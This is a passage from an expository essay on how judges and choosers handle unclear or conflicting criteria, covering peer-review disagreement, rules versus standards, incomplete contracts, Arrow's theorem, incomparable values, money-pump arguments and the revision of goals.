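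Some panels agree more often. Two Australian panels independently considered the same 60 applications for early-career medical research funding and agreed on 83% of them, with 23% funded by both panels and 60% by neither.

Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated a newer trial in which the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had the same proposals judged by a conventional panel and by the applicants, who reviewed one another's work. Figures from RoRI (2025), the research institute involved, show that of 140 proposals, the applicants recommended 10 and the panel recommended 11. Three proposals were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025) reports that nine of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's shortlist. The two procedures therefore agreed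 fairly well about which half of the proposals was stronger, but not about which of those to fund. Because both the procedures and the people differed, the trial can't show how much of the disagreement came from each.

### Noise or different standards

Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 3 out of 7 and another gives it 6. The first may be stricter with everyone (*level noise*). One may value careful methods while the other values bold ideas (*pattern noise*). Or the first may have read the proposal late at night and would have given it a 5 the next morning (*occasion noise*). Hesselberg and colleagues take these terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

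A funder can adjust each reviewer's scores to correct for strictness, but in the Norwegian data this would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, and the data can't show how much of that would recur. To find out, a funder could give reviewers some of the same applications again after they had forgotten them. Reviewers with distinctive standards would repeat their verdicts, while verdicts that depended on mood would change.

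Some evidence suggests that reviewers' standards do differ. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but disagreement was about 15% higher in specialist reviews. They suggest that specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, though specialists may also have received harder applications. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reviews earlier research and attributes low agreement mainly to the many aspects reviewers must judge, and less to incompetence. At NeurIPS in 2021, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. They presumably knew the papers well, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

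Other disagreements are minor. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the split decisions what they thought had happened. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. If near misses count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%.

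Committees may also disagree because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the points that the paired committees raised in 2021. The other committee made the same point only one time in eight, and a loosely similar point about one time in three. A language model checked the points against the manuscripts for 101 papers, and points that both committees raised held up no more often than points that only one raised. Some authors had revised their papers by then, which could make a fair criticism look wrong. Even so, the result suggests that many of the points one committee missed were sound. Two committees may share the same standard even if only one of them finds a faulty proof, and a third might find something else. More reviewers or a checklist would help with this, but wouldn't settle a dispute about whether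 boldness matters more than care.

Perfect agreement wouldn't prove that judges were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree completely by accepting the papers with the most references. They also suggest that if errors are unavoidable, some variation may be better than having every committee reject the same kind of good paper. They found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores for the papers accepted in 2014 and the number of citations those papers had received. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. But citations are an imperfect sign of quality, and scores vary less among accepted papers, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

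It may not matter much to applicants why the judges differ. Even if two reviewers each have good reasons for their scores, a young researcher's funding may depend on which of them received the application.

### Leaving the criterion open on purpose

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared two ways to write a law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what counted as excessive.

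Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because someone has to investigate the matter and choose the limit. Standards cost more to apply, because the court has to do that work in each case and drivers have to predict what it will decide. Kaplow argued that the choice therefore depends heavily on how often similar cases arise. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $100 to apply, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. Both cost $110,000 in total for 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper if there are more. This explains why there are exact speed limits but only general duties of care for unusual accidents. A standard can turn into something like a rule if later courts follow the first decision.

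The calculation leaves out mistakes. A speed limit of 55 may be too high in fog and too low on an empty road, and a rule against vehicles in a park may apply to cases its drafters never imagined. A more detailed rule can account for conditions such as fog, but only those its drafters anticipate.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in the theory of *incomplete contracts*, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Two parties may leave a gap in a contract because they can't foresee every situation, because describing them all would cost too much, or because a court couldn't check whether someone had kept the promise, even if both parties could see what happened.

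Suppose a town hires a publisher to supply a reading programme. The contract can state the number of books, but a court couldn't easily decide whether the programme was "well adapted to the pupils". Adapting it would cost the publisher $60,000 and make it worth $100,000 more to the town, but no more to anyone else. Once the publisher has spent the money, the town can bargain over the extra payment. If they split the $100,000 equally, the publisher gets $50,000 and loses $10,000. A publisher who expects this won't adapt the programme, even though adapting it would leave the two of them $40,000 better off in total.

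Grossman and Hart looked at who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and identified this right with ownership. If the publisher ran the school and kept the whole benefit, it would adapt the programme, but the council would have less reason to put in effort. So the right to decide should generally go to the party whose effort matters more, and people can agree on who will hold it even when they can't specify what they want.

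Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to artificial intelligence in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), arguing that the objectives designers give AI systems are inevitably incomplete, as contracts are. They noted that human contracts work partly because courts and shared norms fill the gaps, and suggested that AI systems would need a way to draw on similar norms.

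Leaving the criterion to a later judge works only as well as the judging does. If a single inspector's report on the school had a reliability of 0.25, about the same as a single review in Norway, the council would need nine independent inspectors to reach 0.75. It could also give the inspectors clearer criteria and examples of schools at each level, as Hesselberg and colleagues recommend for grant reviewers. That might make their verdicts more consistent, but the council would then have to partly define a good school itself, which it had hoped to leave to the inspectors.

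## Conflicting goals and options that cannot be ranked

A council that defines a good school for itself will probably end up with several goals. Suppose it has settled on two, better reading and better music, and agreed how to score a plan on each from 0 to 10. Both goals are clear, and the council can find out the scores without waiting decades or consulting an inspector. But the plan that most improves reading may do little for music, so the council still needs a way to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other. The navy's departments had the same difficulty when they had to trade armour for speed.

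### Dominance and weights

| Plan | Reading | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Reading plan | 9 | 3 |
| Music plan | 4 | 9 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Current timetable | 5 | 3 |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The reading plan dominates the current timetable because it does better on reading and no worse on music. None of the three new plans dominates another. The options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto set*. The council can discard the current timetable without deciding how much music matters, but it can't use dominance to choose among the three new plans.

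The usual next step is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. With equal weights, the reading plan scores 6.0 and the music plan 6.5. With a weight of 0.6 on reading and 0.4 on music, the reading plan scores 6.6 and the music plan 6.0, so the order reverses. The two plans tie when the weight on reading is 6/11, or about 0.545.

These weights set an exchange rate between reading and music. A council that switches from the music plan to the reading plan gains five points of reading and loses six points of music. At equal weights, a point of reading is worth a point of music, so the switch loses more than it gains. At weights of 0.6 for reading and 0.4 for music, a point of reading is worth 1.5 points of music, so the five points gained are worth 7.5 points of music, more than the six lost.

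An exchange rate also depends on the units. If the council marked music out of 100 and kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the music plan would win by 38.4 to 17.4. So even if councillors agree that reading matters more than music, they can't set the weights until they decide how much music they would give up for a given gain in reading.

The compromise plan scores 6 whatever the weights, and the better of the other two always scores at least 6.27, so the compromise never wins, even though neither of the others dominates it. A council that wants a school to be reasonably good at everything could instead rank each plan by the lower of its two scores. The compromise would then win with 6, against 4 for the music plan and 3 for the reading plan. Choosing to add up weighted scores is therefore also a decision about what the council values.

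### When criteria vote

The council might hope to avoid weights by counting how many criteria favour each option. But majorities of criteria can form a cycle, as they do with these three sites for a new school building:

| Site | Short journeys | Space | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Mill | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Park | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose a council is comparing three sites, Hill, Mill and Park, on journeys, price and space. Hill is better than Mill on journeys and price, Mill is better than Park on journeys and space, and Park is better than Hill on space and price. Whichever site the council picks, another site is better on two of the three criteria.

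In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow was writing about voters, but the mathematics is the same if each "voter" is a criterion that ranks the options. Suppose we want a rule that turns the criteria's rankings into one overall ranking and meets four requirements:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
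3. If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
4. The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

The fourth requirement excludes some familiar methods, including awarding points by rank. Suppose two criteria rank four options A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. The council awards three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C and D drop out and the council awards one point for first place, A wins by 2 to 1, although each criterion still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

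Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of criteria, every rule that meets the four requirements gives one criterion complete control, so that whenever it ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. This would be a dictatorship if the criteria were voters, but it is sometimes acceptable among criteria, as when a rescue team puts saving lives before saving property. If short journeys had complete control over the choice of site, however, the council would have to prefer Hill to Mill because Hill scores one point higher on journeys, even though it scores eight points lower on space.

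A council with only one decision to make doesn't need a rule for every possible combination of rankings, which helps if its actual rankings fit together. For example, suppose the sites differed only in size, and each criterion ranked them by how close they were to the best size on that criterion. With an odd number of criteria, majorities then couldn't form a cycle. However, the council's actual rankings of Hill, Mill and Park do produce a cycle.

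Rankings also leave out the size of the differences between options, which the council knows. Mill loses to Hill by one point each on journeys and price, but wins by eight on space. If a point counts equally on every scale, the totals are 22 for Mill, 19 for Park and 16 for Hill, and the cycle disappears. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the size of differences within each criterion isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. The council also has to be able to compare differences across criteria, which an exchange rate allows.

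The council can also rank the sites using other kinds of information. If it can tell whether a 5 for price is better or worse than a 2 for journeys, it can rank the sites by their lowest score. If each scale has a meaningful zero, it can multiply each site's scores together, because changing the units of one scale then changes every product by the same factor, without changing the ranking. Mill comes first by either method. Multiplying doesn't require the council to compare one scale with another, but it assumes that doubling the score on one criterion exactly makes up for halving the score on another, which the council may not accept.

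### The small-improvement argument

The council could ask itself how many points of music a point of reading is worth. It might be sure that the answer is at least one and at most one and a half, but have no opinion about anything in between. The weight on reading is then between 0.5 and 0.6. The music plan wins at one end of that range and the reading plan at the other, so the council can't rank them. Further thought might narrow the range, but philosophers disagree about whether it must always narrow to a single number.

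The best-known reason for doubt comes from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of the reasoning, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the *small-improvement argument*. Applied to the careers, it runs as follows:

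1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly better-paid version of the legal career is better than the original.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the original legal career and the musical career are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

If the premises are true, the careers are *incomparable*, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. The council's plans fit the same pattern. Raising the reading plan's reading score from 9 to 9.1 improves it, but at equal weights it still scores 6.05 against the music plan's 6.5. It wouldn't overtake the music plan across the whole range of weights until its reading score reached 10.

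*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the argument from these three judgements about careers is one of three similar arguments for incomplete rankings, and concludes that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. The paper adds that such a problem arguably arises only if the ranking is complete. A complete ranking has to turn "not better" into "equal or worse". Music would then be at least as good as the better-paid legal career, which is better than the original legal career, which is at least as good as music. This cycle disappears if the person leaves music and law unranked.

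### Four explanations

Raz took the judgements at face value and thought that reason doesn't rank the two careers. He also thought that some valuable things depend on people's refusal to rank them. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that part of being capable of companionship is believing that it can't be measured against money. He didn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose money would be acting against reason. Chang objected that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

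The philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl challenge incomparability more generally, relying partly on a principle called *Strong Monotonicity*. According to this principle, anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose the standard for a good career falls between the original legal career and the better-paid one, so that only the better-paid one of the two is good. If the musical career is also good, it is better than the original legal career, which contradicts premise 1. If it isn't good, the better-paid legal career is better than music, which contradicts premise 3. So anyone who accepts both premises has to reject the principle or deny that a standard could fall there. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) answers the arguments based on Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability.

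Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but thinks a fourth relation can still hold between them, which she calls being *on a par*. Suppose we compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Now imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that a small difference of one kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

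Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The argument resembles the reasoning that someone who is a child one day must still be a child the next. Small steps don't always preserve childhood, so they may not preserve comparability either. The objection leaves open whether parity exists, but it removes one of the main reasons for believing in it.

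The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a less mysterious account of parity. One option is better than another if it is rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. This fits the careers well, since two sensible people with the same talents might choose differently. Rabinowicz's scheme allows 15 logically possible relations when it also counts the absence of a preference, so there may be more relations than Chang's four.

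John Broome, a philosopher and economist, prefers to explain the examples by vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and on this view it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly concludes that we can't use the argument to tell incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Explaining the examples by vagueness has the advantage of assuming less, because we already know that language is vague.

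Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. If the lawyer's pay keeps rising, the legal career eventually becomes clearly better than the musical one, but not at any exact dollar. Shortly before that, it is false that music is better but unclear whether law is. Under Broome's *collapsing principle*, law is then better after all, so the unclear region disappears. A zone of incomparability therefore could not have vague edges. Broome thought the edges are obviously vague, so he concluded that there is no such zone.

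Philosophers have raised many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Suppose we call one school "better all round" than another only if it is better at both reading and music. North School is clearly better than South School at reading, and it is a borderline case whether it is better at music. It is false that South School is better all round, and unclear whether North School is. The collapsing principle implies that North School is better all round, even though it is still a borderline case whether it is better at music.

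The vagueness view also has trouble explaining why these choices feel so hard. If someone is borderline tall, we can stipulate that they count as tall, and no serious question remains. But a person who chooses law by stipulating a meaning for "better career" may still wonder whether they chose well.

Finally, one career may be better, or the two exactly equal, without our knowing which. That would keep the ranking complete and explain why people hesitate. Ignorance certainly explains some cases, since nobody choosing a career can foresee how it will go. But the judgements seem to hold even when we imagine both lives in full detail. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such imprecision as "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Ignorance alone also doesn't explain why a small raise fails to settle the choice. Someone unsure of the true values could still compare expected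 values. If those were exactly equal, the raise would settle the choice, and if they weren't, the person would already have a reason to choose one career.

### Optimal and maximal options

Whichever explanation is right, the person still has to choose a career. Sen distinguished two standards they could use. An *optimal* option is at least as good as every alternative, while a *maximal* option has no better alternative. If law and music are incomparable, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. If the better-paid legal career is also available, the original legal career is no longer maximal, but music and the better-paid legal career are.

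When a ranking is complete, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When it is incomplete, there may be no optimal option, but any finite list has at least one maximal option as long as the "better than" relation contains no cycles. A donkey that can't rank two haystacks has no optimal choice, but starving is worse than eating either haystack, so it should eat one.

Chang rejects Sen's more permissive standard. She thinks a choice is justified only by some positive relation between the options, such as being better or being on a par. If no such relation held between law and music, neither choice could be objectively rational. Raz disagreed, arguing that good reasons for a career can justify choosing it even if they don't defeat the reasons for the other. Raz's view seems more plausible, since both careers are clearly better than doing nothing, and a standard that no available choice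 could meet wouldn't help anyone decide.

Economists have worked out how to represent incomplete rankings with numbers. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought it described people inaccurately and was hard to accept even as an ideal. His own theory gave each option a single number, with better options always getting higher numbers. But incomparable options got numbers too, so no one could tell from the numbers alone which pairs a person had ranked.

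Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. For lotteries *f* and *g* and a set of utility functions *U*,

*f* is at least as good as *g* exactly when *E*[*u*(*f*)] ≥ *E*[*u*(*g*)] for every *u* in *U*,

where *E*[*u*(*f*)] is the expected value of *u* for lottery *f*. One option is better only if every function in the set rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher. When the functions disagree about which is higher, the options are incomparable.

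Each weight on reading in the council's range, from 0.5 to 0.6, gives one utility function. The plans' scores change in a straight line as the weight changes, so the council only needs to check the two ends. The reading and music plans remain incomparable, but the compromise drops out because the reading plan ties with it at 0.5 and beats it at 0.6. If the council allowed every weight from 0 to 1, it would be left with the Pareto set, and if it allowed only one, it would have a complete ranking. The council can therefore narrow its options by agreeing on a range, even if it never agrees on a single weight.

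Actual preferences may not fit this theory, because it allows them to be incomplete but not intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both in data on choices under uncertainty. Most existing theories relax either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. Models that relax both are coherent in principle, but nobody had yet put one into the standard form for choice under risk and tested it.

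### Trading down

If a chooser may take any maximal option, a series of permissible choices can leave them worse off. Suppose Raz's musician-lawyer starts with the better-paid legal career, A⁺, swaps it for the musical career, B, and then swaps B for the lower-paid legal career, A. Both swaps are permissible because B is incomparable with A⁺ and with A. But the chooser now has A, which is worse than A⁺. If they then pay a fee to get A⁺ back, the process can begin again.

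Unlike a person with cyclic preferences, this chooser has no preference for making any of the swaps and could refuse any of them. Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), accepts that a cautious chooser can also avoid the simple version of the trap by looking ahead. Anyone holding A⁺ who knows about both offers can see that the first swap might lead to A and can't lead to anything better than A⁺, so they should turn it down.

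Gustafsson argues that this caution can itself be exploited. Suppose a chooser begins with the legal career and knows which offers will come and in what order. A difference of $100 or $200 isn't enough to make either career better than the other.

| Stage | Stop here and take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus $100 | Go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | Law, minus $200 | Go on to stage 3 |
| 3 | Music | Go on to stage 4 |
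| 4 | Law at no cost | Take music, minus $100 |

The chooser works backwards from stage 4, where they might take either option because the two are incomparable. At stage 3, continuing might therefore lead to music minus $100, which is worse than music, and can't lead to anything better than music. A cautious chooser would stop and take music. At stage 2, they would then be choosing between law minus $200 and music, and might take either. At stage 1, continuing might therefore lead to law minus $200, which is worse than law minus $100, and can't lead to anything better than law minus $100. So the cautious chooser pays $100 immediately to keep a legal career that they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

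The principle of caution is one weak point. At stage 3, going on could lead to a slightly worse musical career, but it could also lead to the legal career at no cost, which the chooser doesn't consider worse than music. For someone who can't rank the two careers, facing both possibilities needn't be worse than music.

A more important reply is that the chooser can take past options into account, for instance by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, someone in the simple trap who has given up A⁺ for B will refuse to swap B for A. In Gustafsson's version, a chooser who turns down law minus $100 at stage 1 can't take law minus $200 at stage 2. If they turn down music at stage 3, they can't take music minus $100 at stage 4, so they keep the legal career for free. They end up with law or music without losing any money.

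Gustafsson's argument excludes this rule by assuming that only the options still available should affect a choice. On this view, options the chooser turned down earlier are sunk costs, like the price of a cinema ticket for a dull film. *There are no coherence theorems*, which discusses whether advanced AI systems would have to satisfy axioms like completeness, argues that the money pump for completeness depends on the assumption that such systems wouldn't follow this kind of rule, and that this assumption is probably false.

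The comparison with sunk costs is not very convincing here. People who sit through a dull film because they paid for it give up a better evening. The rule, by contrast, never requires anyone to take an option they consider worse than another available one. It uses the past only when their preferences don't decide between the options.

Gustafsson also resists it because he holds that if a series of choices is irrational but the chooser's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the series must be irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny this in their account of vague projects, where a writer can fail to finish a book without any single break being a mistake. Someone who agrees with them can fault the pattern of swaps without faulting any one swap or the incomplete preferences behind it.

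Broome argues that someone who chooses law over music has also rejected any worse version of the musical career. They can still rationally switch to that worse version later, as long as they repudiate their earlier choice, even though they end up worse off than they could have been. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Chang and others add that committing to a career can create new reasons to stay in it.

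### Gambles between incomparable options

Chance raises a separate problem for incomplete rankings. In a choice like one the philosopher Caspar Hare imagined, a coin toss decides which career each of two tickets gives. The first ticket gives a better-paid legal career on heads and a better-paid musical career on tails. The second gives the ordinary musical career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two prizes cannot be ranked. But the first ticket offers the same chance of each career with better pay, so Hare concluded that we should take it. Philosophers who compare the tickets one coin result at a time disagree with him.

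In Hare's case, at least one possible prize from the first ticket, better-paid law, is better than a possible prize from the second, ordinary law. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes a case in which even this is not true. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and small improvements to either don't make them comparable. A coin toss decides which of these lives Ann and Ben each get.

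| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

Lottery 2 seems better for each person. Ann has an even chance of being an artist or a banker in both lotteries, but Lottery 2 gives her a better life if she becomes an artist. The same is true of Ben. By a principle the paper calls *Personal Good*, one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, without changing anyone's chance of existing.

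But every possible result of Lottery 2 seems incomparable with every possible result of Lottery 1. If an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, then two artists, or two bankers, should be incomparable with one of each. By the principle of *Negative Dominance*, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. So Lottery 2 is not better. The two principles contradict each other, and Tarsney and colleagues suggest that the mistake may be to suppose that lives can be incomparable. The paper, titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in its 2025 revision, also extends the argument to many other incomplete moral rankings, including rankings of lotteries.

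The council's weights show how someone could resist this conclusion. Suppose an artist's life scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security, a banker's scores 4 and 9, and the weight on freedom can be anything from 0.5 to 0.6. A better-off artist scores 3.1 for security. Adding up the two lives gives these totals:

| Weight on freedom | Lottery 1, heads or tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails | Lottery 2, average |
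|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 12.55 |
| 0.6 | 12.6 | 13.28 | 12.0 | 12.64 |

Lottery 2 has the higher average at both ends of the range of weights, so it also has the higher average at every weight in between. At each end, one of its results is better than every result of Lottery 1, but that result is tails at a weight of 0.5 and heads at 0.6. Negative Dominance requires a single result that is better at every weight, and Lottery 2 has no such result.

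Tarsney and colleagues discuss a weaker principle that fits this reasoning. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if every acceptable way of completing the ranking makes some result of the first better than some result of the second, though these results can differ from one completion to the next. They conjecture that this version is compatible with Personal Good when the number of possible results is finite. It suits people who, like Broome, think of an incomplete ranking as indeterminate between several complete ones. Philosophers who compare gambles one coin result at a time have much less use for it, because their approach implies the original Negative Dominance.

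Lederman instead keeps Negative Dominance. A consumer might want an extra apple and an extra orange, but have no preference about gaining four of one fruit at the cost of two of the other. Suppose a coin toss would give them four apples for two oranges on heads, and four oranges for two apples on tails. On average they gain one of each, which they want, but they will get only one of the two trades, and they don't prefer either to what they have. Lederman thinks they needn't prefer the gamble.

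This view requires giving up the axiom of *Independence*, which the sets of utility functions satisfy. Under Independence, if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of some further prize doesn't change that preference. Lederman proves that a theory without full Independence can consistently combine incomplete preferences with Negative Dominance. But Independence is a standard axiom of expected utility theory, so giving it up also affects many choices that don't involve options that cannot be ranked.

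Some people reject Personal Good instead. Egalitarians may care whether people end up equal, as well as how good each person's chances were. It also isn't obvious that a lottery can be good for a person at all, since nobody benefits from how their life might have gone. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that these reasons have no particular connection with incomparability. They can also adjust the example so that the lottery favoured by Personal Good never does worse on equality.

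Personal Good and Negative Dominance can also conflict when the ranking of results is complete. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many possible results, in which everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life if they exist. In the first result, one person exists and has a bad life. In the second, that person has a good life but two others have bad ones. In the third, those three have good lives but four others have bad ones, and so on. If a good life counts as 1 and a bad life as −1, the total is always −1. Swapping the good and bad lives gives a lottery that is worse for every individual, but its total is always 1. Personal Good implies that the original lottery is better, but Negative Dominance rules this out for anyone who ranks results by their totals.

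So at least one of the two principles has exceptions even when all options are comparable, which weakens the case for giving up incomparability to save both. It is also odd to use principles about gambles to find out whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, since we normally compare the lives first and then decide which gambles to accept. Defenders of incomplete rankings can most naturally give up Negative Dominance in its original form, but they must then accept that one gamble can be better than another even though nobody can point to a result that makes it better.

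## Goals chosen or revised along the way

People often adopt or change goals as they work, and a criterion written at the start may then no longer fit. Someone who can't rank a legal career against a musical one still has to choose, and ten years in an orchestra may change what they want from a career.

Suppose a retired accountant wants something worthwhile to do. She *chooses a goal* when she joins a choir instead of a chess club. She *makes the goal more specific* when she decides that singing well means learning the alto part of a Bach motet by Christmas. She *discovers what she wanted* if she realises she had mainly missed company, and that the chess club would have done just as well. She *acquires a new value* if, after a year of rehearsals, she comes to love music that used to bore her.

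Changes to a goal can go wrong in different ways. A specific goal can be a poor version of the broad one, as when a singer learns all the notes but sings them badly. She can also be mistaken about what she wanted. It is harder to say what would make a new value a mistake, because it doesn't have to match anything she wanted before.

### Whether people can reason about ends

Many philosophers credit David Hume with the view that people can't use reason to decide what to want. Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is the "slave of the passions". On this view, people get their ends from their desires and use reason to work out the means. Aristotle had made a similar-sounding remark, that doctors don't deliberate about whether to heal.

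On this view, a conclusion about what to do moves people to act because it draws on a desire they already have. The view can also explain how people choose some of their ends. The accountant already wanted something worthwhile to do, and joining the choir satisfied that want. The philosopher David Schmidtz called such wants *maieutic* ends, from the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve them by acquiring other ends.

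But wanting something worthwhile to do doesn't settle whether to sing. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai's "Deliberation Is of Ends", from the early 1960s, reversed Aristotle's remark. Kolnai held that finding the means to a settled end largely consists of gathering information, and that people deliberate in the full sense when ends compete. A doctor who never questions whether to heal may still ask whether to operate on a frail patient who would rather spend their last months at home.

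Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's own account allows for this kind of thinking. Some things are means to an end, as a cloak is a means of keeping warm. Others are *constituents* of an end, which means that having them counts as achieving it, wholly or in part. The bus gets the accountant to rehearsal, but singing in tune is part of singing well. She needs to know what causes what to find a means, but for a constituent she has to work out what the end consists of. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle regarded this as partly an intellectual problem.

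Richardson (1994) made this the basis of a theory in *Specifying ends*. Richardson uses "specification" for the relation between a broad end and a more definite version of it, although the more definite version may still fall well short of one that could be tested mechanically.

Suppose a woman wants her father, who lives alone and has fallen twice, to have a good old age. She first takes this to mean keeping him safe, which suggests a nursing home. But he wants to keep his garden and eat when he likes, and she realises that neither of them would call a safe life without those things a good old age. She tries "living safely at home", but nobody can make the stairs safe. She settles on "living at home with a bed downstairs and a daily visitor, for as long as he can manage the garden, even at some risk of another fall". A neighbour could now check whether the arrangement is working and tell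 when it is time to reconsider.

Under Richardson's definition, whatever achieves the specific end must also count as achieving the broad one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the broad end. "In the cheapest home available" fails the relevance condition, because the price affects her savings but not whether his old age is good. Richardson also holds that the ends people start with aren't absolute. "Keep him safe" can be a real aim of hers without applying in every case, so she can qualify it without abandoning it.

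A follower of Hume can accept that people do all this and still deny that reason guides it. Richardson takes this objection seriously, and his earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, examined how people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answers that they should look for the version that fits best with their other ends, and revise any ends that don't hold up on reflection. Fit alone seems too weak a test, though, because a daughter who cares chiefly about her inheritance could settle on a cheap version of a good old age for her parent that fits everything else she wants.

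The follower of Hume might add that the daughter has only found out which of her existing desires is strongest. This is hard to refute, but it doesn't explain why she could get the answer wrong, for instance by forgetting how much the garden means to him. Deliberation also seems to change ends in ways that strength of desire doesn't explain. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, that learning what the things we desire are really like can show us that they are incompatible, and that reason then requires us to revise our desires. Someone who wants both fame and a private life may learn from a famous neighbour that the two conflict. The case for reasoning about what an end consists of is therefore fairly strong, though it is weaker for ends unconnected to anything the person already cares about.

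### Acting before the goal is clear

The daughter at least started with a broad goal, but James March, an organisation theorist who wrote a classic book with Simon, thought that people often have to act with less. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) observed that a rational choice requires two guesses, one about its future consequences and one about the chooser's future preferences. In an interview with Dong and Workiewicz (2017), he recalled finding that preferences were somewhat unstable and generally inconsistent and imprecise. He said that if intelligent behaviour means satisfying your preferences, it is hard to define intelligent behaviour when those preferences are changing and in conflict.

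*The Technology of Foolishness*, a course handout on an essay of the same name that March published in the early 1970s, lists three things he thought modern society takes on faith: that people's purposes exist before they choose, that people should act consistently, and that they should calculate the likely effects of their actions instead of relying on intuition or tradition. March argued that people sometimes need to do things for which they have no good reason yet, because that is how they find better goals. Parents already treat a five-year-old's wants as provisional, and get the child to try things in the hope that better wants will develop. March suggested that adults should treat their own goals as hypotheses too, and should sometimes play, meaning relax their usual rules for a while to see what happens.

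Simon reached a similar view of design in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The architect in his 1973 paper recalled missing requirements, but in the book new goals come from the work itself. Simon compared this to painting in oils, where each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what the picture should be. His example from public life was the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh. He thought its main result was to show that the site could have an attractive centre, which led to much more building and changed how residents saw their city. He considered architects' arguments about how the new buildings looked largely irrelevant.

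By that standard, however, almost any project that leads to further projects would be a success. Simon's partial answer was that planners should leave their successors with real choices and more knowledge. That rules out some plans, but counting choices isn't enough. A city that demolishes an old neighbourhood, for example, gains a dozen building sites but loses the option of keeping the neighbourhood.

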